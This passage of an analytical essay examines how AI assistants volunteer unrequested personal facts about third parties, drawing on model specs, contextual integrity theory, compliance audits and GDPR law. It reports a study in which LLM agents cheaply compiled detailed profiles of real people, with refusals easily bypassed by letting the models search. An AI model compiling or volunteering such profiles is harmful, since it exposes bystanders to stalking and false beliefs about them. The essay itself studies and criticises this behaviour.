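In a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions "only literally" fails people in situations they didn't anticipate. The homeowner is in such a situation. But OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it puts its own judgment in place of the person's. Under the Spec, the model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked and then let the user decide. An assistant that followed this advice would tell the homeowner about the conviction, then write the message if they still wanted to send it.

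According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should also cover all its bases, if possible, when a question is ambiguous. That is sensible for a question about lawn care, but it could make over-answering worse. If someone asks for the name of a performer such as Siri Dahl, whose legal name Grok published, the model could give both the stage name and the legal name.

Two other additions favor restraint. Mowshowitz describes several new pages on using memories and other context, including a warning against giving away private information. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the fifth value, care, means attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms. An answer about a dentist affects the dentist as well as the user, and most receptionists would know not to mention the divorce to a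 caller.

OpenAI also removed most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style. On the same day, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, it updated GPT-6 to give more concise answers to signed-out ChatGPT users and those on the Free and Go plans, but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. Shorter answers probably contain fewer stray facts about people, but even a short answer can include someone's home address.

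### Anthropic's constitution and xAI's terms

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its model Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behavior, and notes that Anthropic chose to explain its reasons at length. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

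In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to pay attention to goals that people haven't stated. Claude should share relevant information by default, unless other considerations outweigh this. For example, the information might not be useful enough, it might be hazardous to third parties, or a business using Claude might have a legitimate reason to withhold it. Privacy and access to information are among the many values Claude should weigh when it decides how to help, and Anthropic doesn't rank them.

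xAI's terms of service are a much thinner source. The privacy clause that Harrison Dupré quotes is a rule for users. It sets no standard for how literally Grok should read a question or which facts it should volunteer, so it can't settle a conflict between the two duties.

### Which duty prevails

An assistant's duty to volunteer useful information conflicts with its duty to protect third parties whenever the useful fact is about somebody else. OpenAI resolves this conflict by putting the exposure of private information under root rules, which outrank any user request, so privacy takes priority once the model has classified a fact as private.

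The ranking doesn't help classify the contractor's conviction, and the classification determines whether the model may warn the homeowner. A roofer isn't a public figure, and many people would call a criminal conviction sensitive, so a model that applied the October 2025 rule strictly might say nothing while the homeowner paid the deposit. But the contractor also offers services to the public, like the agents in Plano, and the conviction is about those services, which would allow the model to give the warning. This second reading seems better because it fits the purpose of the rule, but OpenAI's examples don't require it.

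Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment. By default, Claude shares only relevant information, so it would leave out the divorce without having to consider privacy. The conviction is relevant, and Claude should mention it unless something outweighs the homeowner's interest. Both results are right. But outsiders can't predict from Anthropic's text whether Claude would mention the 20-year-old shoplifting conviction, or show afterward that it broke a rule.

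Better examples would help with either approach. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in October 2026 have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. His criticism also applies to the Acme example, since credit card numbers are obviously private. It would be more useful to include an example where a private person's record is relevant to a user's savings, or one where a harmless question turns up a home address.

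### Do models follow these rules?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that its models will always behave as intended. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) carried out what they describe as the first systematic audit of models against their developers' own published rules. They split three documents into statements: 46 from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from an earlier Anthropic constitution, and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a Google research model. For each statement, GPT-4.1 invented scenarios and wrote test prompts, of which the researchers kept 20. They gave the prompts to 16 models, and a judge model marked each response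 as compliant or not. For their main result, they used a developer's own model as the judge, reasoning that a model should at least follow its developer's rules as judged by that developer's own model. Anthropic scored about 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%.

Those averages cover everything from optimism to political manipulation, so they don't measure privacy specifically. Ahmed and colleagues also scored each of OpenAI's statements separately, but the two they analyze most closely are about how to refuse and how to prevent imminent harm. Even a high score on the privacy rule would reveal little about over-answering, because the prompts are based on the wording of each rule. Prompts based on a rule about requests for private information will mostly be such requests and, like Futurism's test of Grok, leave out harmless questions.

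The judges also read rules too literally. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm called for disclaimers and generic advice, and the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save a life. A judge that reads the privacy rule just as literally might pass an answer containing an address because nobody had requested the address.

OpenAI has since published its own test with newer models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) uses 596 prompts, written with the help of models, to cover 225 specific points in the Spec. Each prompt comes with a short note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

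The notes should reduce the literalism that Ahmed and colleagues found, because they show the grader what matters in each case. But Guo and Wolfe have fewer than three prompts per point on average, and they report results by major section of the Spec instead of by rule. They caution that the percentages don't reflect how often each situation comes up in real use. They tested text-only conversations, mostly simple everyday ones, and still plan to expand their coverage of tool use. An assistant that searches the web for a dentist's opening hours is using a tool, so the scores are weak evidence of what it would add to the answer.

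## Can a disclosure be wrong when every fact in it was already public?

OpenAI's rule on private information covers information that is already online. The rule makes sense only if repeating a published fact can be wrong, and many people would deny that. The dentist's home address is in a property register and the divorce is in a court file. Anyone can look them up, so an assistant that mentions them reveals no secrets and, on this view, at worst wastes a patient's time.

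There are two main reasons to think a disclosure can be wrong even when every fact in it was already public. A fact that is harmless in one setting can do damage in another, and several harmless facts can do damage when combined. The opposing view treats privacy as secrecy, which a fact loses for good once strangers can find it.

### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) built a theory of privacy around settings. She wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, such as video cameras and the cards that record what shoppers buy. Older theories of privacy didn't explain this well, since people in a shop aren't hiding from anyone.

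The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that each sphere of social life has its own rules for distributing goods. Nissenbaum drew on this idea to argue that each social context has norms about which personal information is appropriate there and where it may go next. Contextual integrity means that information flows according to those norms. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not of their salary.

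Nissenbaum developed the theory in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She describes privacy as a right to live in a world where information about people mostly flows as they expect it to, not as a right to control personal information or restrict access to it.

An informational norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may be shared. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives an example from US health privacy law. A health provider may disclose a patient's psychotherapy notes to the patient only with the psychiatrist's prior approval. The provider is the sender, the patient is both recipient and data subject, and the approval requirement is the transmission principle. Other common transmission principles include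 the data subject's consent, a promise of confidentiality, payment, and the recipient's need to know.

Changing one parameter of a disclosure, such as the recipient, can change whether it is appropriate. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) describe a buyer who has just paid for a laptop on an online marketplace. The buyer should give a home address to the delivery team, but not to the retailer's marketing staff, even though the purchase requires an address. Nor should the buyer give it to a courier company's employee who is only chatting about laptops. The address is the same each time, so a list of "sensitive" facts can't distinguish these cases.

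Nissenbaum explicitly rejects definitions that identify privacy with data minimization. She notes that clients expect lawyers to share their educational credentials. So an assistant that adds where a dentist trained has said more than was asked, but it hasn't violated the dentist's privacy. But an assistant may do wrong even when it answers only what was asked, for example by giving a dentist's home address to a stranger.

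### The dentist's hours and home address

Here is how the five parameters look for two facts that an assistant might include when a patient asks about Saturday.

| Parameter | Saturday hours | Home address |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, repeating the practice's website | The assistant, repeating a property register |
| Recipient | A prospective patient | A prospective patient |
| Data subject | The dentist, as the owner of a practice | The dentist, as a private householder |
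| Type of information | Working hours | Where a family lives |
| Transmission principle | The dentist publishes the hours so that patients will come | The register is open to people who look up a property, but the assistant volunteers the address to someone who asked about a practice |
| Verdict | Passes | Fails |

When an assistant gives out a dentist's opening hours, they reach the people the dentist published them for. If it adds the dentist's home address, it takes a fact from a property register into a conversation about dental care, where nobody has any use for it. A receptionist who told every caller where the dentist lived would soon be fired, even though the callers could have found the address themselves.

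Campaign finance law makes many donations public so that voters can see who pays for politics. An assistant serves that purpose when it tells a reporter which local dentists gave money to a candidate, but not when it mentions a dentist's donation to a patient who only wanted an appointment.

The same parameters also apply to the email that books the visit and mentions the patient's lost job. In that email, the user is the data subject and the receptionist is the recipient, so the theory covers disclosure in both directions.

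Nissenbaum argues that repeating a public fact can change the conditions under which it is shared, including who receives it and on what terms. This is her reply to an objection she has heard many times, that anyone may repeat public facts because "public is public". For example, court files contain the same information online as they do on paper in a courthouse, but they reach different people on different terms. Similarly, one company that records a person's shopping cart every time is not equivalent to ten strangers who each glimpse it on a different day.

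Having a right to state a fact doesn't make it good to volunteer. A defender of free speech could object that people may generally publish true facts they obtained lawfully, as newspapers do every day. That is a strong argument about what the law should forbid, but an assistant that leaves the address out of an answer about opening hours hasn't censored anything, since the register is still open and the patient can still ask. The objection is much stronger against an assistant that refuses a direct question, because the person asking then has to go without the fact or look elsewhere.

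### How to find the norm

The comparison with a receptionist relies on a guess about what people expect. That guess is easy, but a theory that depends on norms needs a way to identify them when they are less obvious.

Some norms are in statutes or professional codes. Others are unwritten, and they differ between cultures and change over time. One sign that a norm exists is that people are surprised or angry when someone breaks it, as they are when a friend tells other people about their troubled marriage.

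*A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) describes a survey method in which participants read many short scenarios and rate how appropriate each one is. In one scenario, Instagram acquires a year of data on the participant's physical activity and plans to infer their political views for a national database. The researchers randomly vary the company, the data and the purpose, then measure how much each change affects the ratings.

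According to Nissenbaum, two large surveys of this kind found that people pay attention to all five parameters. Her research with Kirsten Martin also found that people have strong and systematic privacy expectations about information in public records, including whether someone voted in the last election. This is direct evidence that people don't stop caring about a fact once it is public. But that research appeared in 2017, before assistants wrote search answers, and a survey of people's expectations doesn't show that those expectations are right.

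Once someone has written the norms down, a computer can check whether a message follows them. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) turned part of the theory into formal logic. Each norm is a formula about who sends what kind of information, about whom and to whom. The formula can also refer to past and future events, such as whether a parent has already consented. A message complies if, for every personal fact in it, at least one positive norm allows the flow and no negative norm forbids it. An answer containing the dentist's hours and divorce would therefore fail because of the divorce, even if the hours were fine to share.

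Barth and colleagues could express many of the privacy rules in US health, children's and financial law this way. Language model researchers have since built benchmarks around the same parameters. But the logic can't supply a missing norm, and many norms for AI assistants are missing. People asking about a dentist expect very different answers from a receptionist, a phone directory, a gossipy friend and a private investigator. The friend, for example, might well mention the divorce. Nobody has settled which of these an assistant should resemble.

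Contextual integrity seems to offer the least help with the newest technology, which is a serious objection to it. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, deal with this by allowing three results when someone compares a flow of information with the norms. The flow may conform, which ends the analysis. If it breaches a norm, or if no norm covers it, someone has to evaluate the practice on its merits.

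### When a flow may break a norm

A new practice can also overcome an old norm through that evaluation. In the book's nine-step procedure, an analyst first describes the practice, its context, the people involved, the transmission principles and the existing norms, then notes any departures. A departure counts as a prima facie violation, meaning it is wrong unless someone can justify it. In the last three steps, the analyst considers the harms and wider moral stakes, then the effect on the purposes of the context, and finally recommends for or against the practice. Kumar and colleagues find that computing researchers mostly use only the descriptive half, so they can report that a practice breaks a norm without saying whether that is bad.

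Nissenbaum deliberately presumes in favor of existing norms because she hopes that a long-standing norm reflects a compromise between many interests. She concedes that critics may call this naive, since some norms last only because they suit powerful people. Old norms are therefore subject to the same evaluation and can be rejected.

Doctors, for example, keep patients' conditions confidential, but they must report certain infectious diseases to health officials, even though some patients would rather they didn't. Nissenbaum accepts this reporting because it serves the purpose of health care, which includes stopping the spread of disease. Telling employers or advertisers would work against that purpose, because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away.

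Few people would expect an assistant to bring up a court record while drafting a message, so warning the homeowner about the roofer's fraud conviction before they paid a deposit may well break a norm. The warning is still easy to defend, because people hire tradespeople on the understanding that they will do the work. The roofer's interest in a fresh start is a good reason to leave out the 20-year-old shoplifting conviction, but a much weaker reason to hide a recent fraud against customers.

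The dentist's home address is an easier case. The answer doesn't need it, so almost nothing weighs against the risk to the family. An analyst can rule out disclosing it without first deciding whether an assistant is more like a receptionist or a friend. For over-answering, at least, this is the best reply to the complaint about missing norms.

Nissenbaum's nine steps don't settle every case. A dentist's drunk-driving arrest has some relevance to someone choosing a dentist, but disclosing it does some harm. Nissenbaum doesn't say how to weigh the two, so two careful people could follow all nine steps and disagree.

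If assistants spend a few years adding relatives and home addresses to their answers, people will come to expect it, and a survey of norms might then find nothing wrong. Only the evaluative steps would still reveal the problem, and computing researchers tend to skip them.

### Facts that do more damage together

So far the test has covered one fact at a time, so it misses what facts reveal together. The dentist's Saturday hours pass the test on their own, but anyone who also has the home address knows when the dentist is likely to be out of the house.

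The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2006) lists this problem, aggregation, among the privacy harms in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* summarizes his four groups of harms as collecting information, processing it, disseminating it, and invading people's lives. Aggregation is a kind of processing, so it can harm someone even if nobody collects a new fact, because the harm comes from combining the facts. Solove also lists increased accessibility, which means making a public fact easier to reach. An assistant that adds only the home address makes it more accessible, and one that adds the address, the school and the divorce also combines facts.

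An assistant can't use a list like this to decide which disclosures are justified. Solove (2026) still defends the taxonomy over attempts to find the essence of privacy, arguing that a taxonomy is more inclusive and can change as new problems appear. The taxonomy identifies what can go wrong when someone combines public facts, and contextual integrity complements it by offering a way to judge a particular combination.

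Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison that shows how few facts may need to be combined to reveal something new. At a party, a priest mentions that the first person who confessed to him had committed a murder. Later, a man greets the priest and says he was the first person whose confession the priest heard. Any guest who heard both remarks knows that the man is a murderer, although neither remark alone would have been enough to show this.

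Companies do the same with far more data. The US retailer Target worked out from shopping records which customers were pregnant. According to Nissenbaum, companies tend to assume that if they may hold purchase records, they may also hold whatever they infer from them. She argues that the norms for the inferred fact should apply instead, so a pregnancy inferred from purchases of vitamins and toiletries should be treated like any other information about a pregnancy. In the dentist's case, the public source of each piece doesn't settle whether a stranger should receive a guide to the family's whereabouts, which is the question that matters.

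An assistant would therefore have to consider what the sentences in an answer reveal together, and perhaps what they add to an earlier answer, as well as checking each sentence separately. This is harder than checking sentences only one at a time, but leaving out facts the user doesn't need makes it easier.

### Practical obscurity

Until recently, most people had some protection against aggregation because it took so much work. The US Supreme Court named this protection in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A CBS reporter and the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group, had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI compiled such records, known as rap sheets, from reports of arrests, charges and convictions that police forces around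 the country sent in.

The journalists argued that Medico had little privacy left to lose because many of those events were already on public record. The Court disagreed because finding the same entries would take a long search through courthouses, archives and police stations, and it held that people have a privacy interest in that "practical obscurity". The FBI could therefore withhold the rap sheet under the Freedom of Information Act. In its *Google Spain* ruling on searches for a person's name, the EU's highest court later expressed concern about similar profiles.

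The decision applies narrowly. The Court was interpreting a law about requests to federal agencies, and it gave weight to the fact that a private citizen's rap sheet reveals little about what the government is doing. It does not stop a newspaper or an AI company from compiling public records. The decision is useful here because it explains why a compilation can be more private than its parts.

To learn the five facts about the dentist, a stranger would once have had to guess the right county, visit the courthouse for the divorce and the property office for the address, request the donation records, and ask around about the school. That effort worked as a rough transmission principle, because only people who wanted the information badly enough would collect it all. Clerks and neighbors might also remember who had been asking.

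Search engines and people-search sites had already removed much of that effort before AI assistants arrived. Over-answering also removes the decision to search. However easy searching becomes, someone still has to choose to investigate the dentist, and most patients never would. If the assistant adds the facts to an answer about Saturday, people receive them without having wanted them.

The Medico case also illustrates the strongest argument against treating compilation as a harm in itself. The journalists who lost were investigating alleged corruption, and compiling scattered records is a large part of investigative reporting. Employers, landlords and charities that work with children also rely on compiled records for background checks. An assistant that avoids compiling records will fail all of these people, especially freelancers who can't afford a commercial database.

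The main reply is that these users ask for the compilation. A reporter who wants a history of a contractor's court cases has a purpose that an assistant can weigh. Leaving a divorce out of an answer about opening hours doesn't hinder that reporter's work. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets companies supply background checks only for certain purposes, and an employer needs the applicant's written permission. These conditions are transmission principles, and an assistant that volunteers a profile follows none of them.

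A more radical objection is that making personal information easy to compile is fairer. Governments and corporations have long been able to assemble files on people, so perhaps everyone else should have the same power. Internet2's excerpts include Nissenbaum's answer that information is a more effective tool for the strong than for the weak, so equal access doesn't produce equal power. That seems true of companies and their customers, but less true of a tenant who can check a landlord's court record for free and is better off for it. Still, the tenant only needs an assistant that answers questions about landlords, and gains nothing if it also brings up a dentist's children.

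### What a profile costs now

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured how much effort it still takes to profile someone. They built an agent, a language model that can run searches and read pages on its own, and gave it only each person's full name and main affiliation. It profiled 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference, all of whom had agreed to take part. Reviewers checked every fact by hand. Chen and colleagues also tested human experts and ordinary AI products on the same people.

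| Who built the profile | Facts per person | Accurate facts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| The agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| The agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| The agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| GPT-4o with ordinary web search | 8 | 71% | 13 seconds |

Chen and colleagues' headline result is over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3 per profile, but this combines different runs. The cost is for Gemini, which took about 21 minutes per person. Only runs using OpenAI's models passed 90% accuracy in less than 10 minutes.

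At 93% accuracy, an average profile of 96 facts contains almost seven false ones. The human experts found far fewer facts, but all of them were correct. The agent's profiles could therefore harm people both by revealing true facts about them to strangers and by leading strangers to believe false ones.

Refusals offered little protection. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of the requests when it had to answer from memory and none when it could search and reason first, but it refused all of them in deep research mode. When run inside the agent, GPT-4o refused to profile 30% of the people, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 each refused about 3%.

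Academics leave an unusually large trail online, and Chen and colleagues describe the exposure they found as a likely upper bound. They also ran the agent, with GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations. It found about 68 valid facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of its facts as accurate. Three quarters of the volunteers discovered information that someone had published without their consent. For one volunteer, the agent combined posts about cafés and restaurants to work out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was shocked, because none of it appeared in any single source.

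These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so a profile today is probably cheaper and more complete. But the experiment measured what an agent finds when someone deliberately asks for a profile, not how often assistants over-answer, and a question about Saturday hours wouldn't normally set off a 20-minute investigation. It does show that an agent can now gather a dentist's divorce, donation and address for about the price of a cup of coffee, when the work of finding them once kept those facts apart.

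Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people how invasive they found different kinds of disclosure. The participants rated profiles that combined several sources as significantly more invasive than inferences from a single source. But when asked whether looking into someone's public information is an invasion of privacy, they gave answers ranging from not at all to severe. People seem to agree much more about the combined profiles than about the search that produces them. That disagreement makes a ban on searching hard to justify, but it is much less of a problem for a rule about what an assistant puts in its answer.

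### Little research on aggregation

Few technical researchers have worked on any of this. Mireshghallah and Li divide privacy incidents involving language models into five kinds, and they reviewed 1,322 papers to see which kinds researchers have studied.

| What happens | Whose data | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats its training data | Users, or bystanders with public data | 48.4% |
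| Whole chats leak from the provider, or users agree to share them without understanding the terms | Users | 43.6% |
| A model infers traits such as age or location from text or photos | Bystanders | 5.8% |
| An assistant leaks chats, documents or other data that it works with | Users | 2.0% |
| A model gathers scattered public facts about a person | Bystanders | 0.2% |

The pet cat's name that ChatGPT's deep research found in a web page's code belongs in the last row. It also illustrates practical obscurity, since hardly anyone reads a page's code. Mireshghallah and Li say such searches can also turn up transgender people's former names, which could lead to discrimination.

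They think the top two rows dominate because large research communities had already formed around certain techniques, such as training a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Those techniques don't protect the dentist, whose data is on public pages that anyone can find with a search. The imbalance is greatest at machine learning conferences, where the bottom three rows make up 4.4% of privacy papers, compared with 20% at language processing conferences.

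An ordinary over-answer doesn't fit any of the rows well. The last row assumes a malicious user. For leaks from retrieved documents, Mireshghallah and Li list the user as the victim, not a bystander like the dentist.

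## What does data minimization law require of an answer?

The closest thing to a legal rule against unrequested personal details is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR covers nearly anything an organization does with information about an identifiable living person, and it has no general exception for information that is already public.

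Two principles in Article 5 matter most for an assistant's answer. Purpose limitation requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimization requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, as quoted in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Principles relating to processing of personal data*. According to Eduverse's *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, the current UK text adds that purpose limitation covers data collected "whether from the data subject or otherwise", which would include facts from web pages.

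An organization also needs a lawful basis under Article 6. The dentist in the running example hasn't consented and has no contract with the AI company, so the company would probably rely on legitimate interests. This basis allows processing necessary for the interests of the company or someone else, such as the patient, unless the dentist's interests or rights outweigh them.

Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves. The dentist's political donation reveals a political opinion, and a donor who is listed in a register because the law requires it hasn't clearly chosen to make that opinion public. Article 9 may also cover the divorce filing. In a 2022 case about declarations of interests in Lithuania,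 the EU's highest court held that a spouse's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. The home address has no special status, even though revealing it can be dangerous.

Under Article 21, people can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds. Article 17 (in the UK's official text, *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*) gives them a right to erasure on several grounds, including that the data are "no longer necessary" for their purpose. Both rights are of little use to a dentist who never learns what an assistant told a patient in a private chat.

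### Who is responsible for the answer?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. OpenAI decides what its public ChatGPT service is for and how it works, so it is the natural controller for the answers. If a directory of dental practices builds its own assistant on OpenAI's model, the directory will usually be the controller and OpenAI its processor. They could also be joint controllers if they decide together why and how to process the data.

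The patient is mostly exempt because the GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", according to CNPD's *CHAPTER I*. The European Commission gives the example of using a private address book to invite friends to a party, and says the activity must have no connection to professional or commercial activity. An employer who looks up a job applicant therefore can't use the exemption. Neither can someone who posts personal details on an open web page, according to a 2003 ruling by the EU's highest court, so a user who tags Grok in a public post may be less protected than a patient in a private chat.

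The user's exemption for household activities doesn't cover the AI company. Under the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for those activities. Patients may tell anyone about losing a job, but if an assistant adds that news to an email booking a dental visit, the company behind the assistant still needs to justify the disclosure.

### The Google Spain case

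In 1998 *La Vanguardia*, a daily newspaper in Catalonia, printed two announcements of a real-estate auction to recover social security debts. They named Mario Costeja González. In March 2010 a Google search for his name still led to both pages, and he complained to Spain's data protection agency. He argued that the matter had been settled for years and was now irrelevant. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages and Google to stop linking to them.

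The agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the announcements on a ministry's orders to attract bidders. It upheld the complaint against Google. Google went to court, and Spain's National High Court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR.

In *Google Spain and Google* (2014), the European Court of Justice held that a search engine processes personal data when it collects, stores, organizes and discloses it, even if a website has already published the same data in the same form. Google is the controller because it decides the purposes and means of its own searching. The court rejected Google's argument that its search engine treats all information on the web alike and that it has no knowledge of or control over the personal data in it.

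The court also explained why search results for a person's name need their own justification. They give any internet user "a structured overview" of what the web contains about that person, and so a more or less detailed profile. Without the search engine, people could have connected those facts only with great difficulty, if at all. This difficulty is close to the practical obscurity that the US Supreme Court recognized in 1989. A list of results can therefore intrude on someone's private life more than the original page does, and can be unlawful even when the page is lawful.

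Google must remove links to true, lawfully published information about a person if the information is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" for the purposes of the search engine's processing. The person doesn't have to show that the results cause harm. The court held that Google's economic interest alone couldn't justify the intrusion on the person's privacy. It also weighed the public's interest in finding the information, but held that the person's rights normally prevail unless a particular reason, such as their role in public life, outweighs them.

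Critics replied that the court had paid too little attention to freedom of expression. They have a point about the starting presumption, since readers also have a right to receive information, and no one represented them in a dispute between Google, a regulator and one man.

### From a list of links to a written answer

Most of this reasoning applies to a search answer, because an assistant that retrieves pages and writes about a dentist also collects, organizes and discloses personal data. Google's argument that it made no selection is even weaker for a system that selects the divorce from 20 pages and puts it in a sentence. The Munich court that ruled on AI Overviews in June 2026 treated them as Google's own words, although that case concerned false claims.

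But *Google Spain* concerned searches for a person's name. Google could leave the auction pages in its index and still show them for other searches. If a patient asks about the practice on the corner without naming the dentist, the ruling, read narrowly, wouldn't apply. That would be odd, because someone who searches for a name at least wants to know about that person, while this patient doesn't. The assistant may also have searched for the dentist's name on its own.

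Removing links also works poorly as a remedy for assistants' answers. Costeja González could identify two links, but an assistant's sources can change from one run to the next, and removing one source might not change the answer much.

It is also an open question how strictly the GDPR's prohibitions on processing sensitive data apply to AI answers. Search engines can't check every page in advance for political opinions or criminal records, so applying the prohibitions strictly could have made search engines almost impossible to run. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the European court held that the prohibitions do apply to search engines, but through a review after a request from the person concerned. An AI company could ask for the same leniency, since it too handles pages it hasn't seen before. However, its model reads the material before writing the answer and can leave out the donation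 without making the answer any less useful to the patient. The case for leniency is therefore fairly weak for unrequested details and stronger for facts the user asked for.

### What regulators have said about generated answers

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published a report by its ChatGPT task force in May 2024. The task force treated prompts and output as a separate stage of processing from training, and concentrated on accuracy when it discussed output. It reasoned that users are likely to believe ChatGPT's answers about people, and that warning them the answers may be wrong isn't enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle.

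In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said that how accurate an output must be depends on what the model is for. In an early 2026 report on AI agents, it wrote that organizations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy. The risks it listed included organizations defining purposes too broadly and agents processing more personal information than their instructions require. The second risk describes over-answering quite well, but the report explored future risks and didn't set binding rules.

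The best-known complaints about chatbot answers also concern accuracy. In 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure and that OpenAI wouldn't correct it. In 2025, it complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer falsely described him as the murderer of two of his sons, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Holmen already knew the true details, but a stranger who asked the same question could have learned them.

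No court or regulator appears to have decided whether true but unneeded details in a chatbot's answer breach data minimization. It is relatively easy to complain about a false statement, such as a claim that a man killed his children, because showing that it is false doesn't require settling the purpose of the answer.

### Does minimization apply to a single answer?

Data minimization covers what an assistant discloses in a reply, as well as what data is collected and stored, because the legal definition of processing includes disclosure. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* states that a company must "collect and process only the personal data that is necessary". In *Google Spain*, the EU's Court of Justice applied the test of excessive data to a list of results. In 2024, in Max Schrems's case against Meta, the court held that minimization bars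 a social network from combining and analyzing all the data it has about someone for advertising without limits on time or type.

It is hard to decide which purpose to measure the answer against. If the purpose is to tell a patient about Saturday, mentioning the dentist's divorce is plainly excessive. But if a company describes its purpose as running a general assistant that gives full and interesting answers, almost any fact about the dentist could serve it. The GDPR requires companies to specify their purposes, but no company can list in advance every question people will ask.

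One solution is to treat answering users' questions as the general purpose and let each question determine which personal data are necessary. This reading seems best because otherwise a company could weaken minimization by describing its product's purpose more broadly, but it does not come from a ruling. A skeptic could reasonably object that regulators would end up editing answers, for example by deciding whether a patient needed to know where the dentist trained.

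Article 25 is more practical. It requires controllers to design their systems to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose. A regulator could therefore ask whether a company had taken reasonable steps to keep home addresses out of answers about opening hours, instead of judging one stray sentence. This approach would also let an assistant read the details it needs to tell two dentists apart, as long as it didn't repeat them.

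### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's summary, the proposal clarifies how companies may rely on legitimate interests when they develop and operate AI systems. Operating a system presumably includes writing answers. The Commission's version also gave people "an unconditional right to object" (LexBlog, 2025), so they wouldn't have to give reasons.

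Another clause, the Commission's proposed Article 9(5), mentions outputs directly. The text, reproduced by the European dentists' body CED (2026), covers sensitive data that remains in training datasets or AI systems despite efforts to avoid it. The company would have to remove any such data it identifies or, if removal took disproportionate effort, protect it "from being used to produce outputs". This could stop a model from revealing a donation it had stored, but not a home address. It's unclear whether the clause would cover a web page that the assistant opens while answering.

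EU governments rejected the provision on legitimate interests in their April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the position they agreed on October 21 includes a version of it. noyb argues in *AI* that this version would let companies do almost anything with personal data "in the context of AI", with no real safeguards beyond duties that already exist. That probably overstates the effect on minimization. The court explained in *Google Spain* that processing must satisfy the data quality principles as well as have a lawful basis, so a company with a legitimate interest in running an assistant would still have to avoid excessive data.

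White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments also kept the existing definition of personal data. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, had strongly urged lawmakers not to narrow it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). None of this is law yet. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions come after that.

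### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About 20 states have broad privacy laws, and most exclude publicly available information from their definition of personal data. The exclusion typically covers government records and information that a company reasonably believes the person or the media has lawfully made available to the general public. Under this exclusion, the dentist's property record, divorce filing and donation are not personal data, so any minimization rules in these laws don't apply to them.

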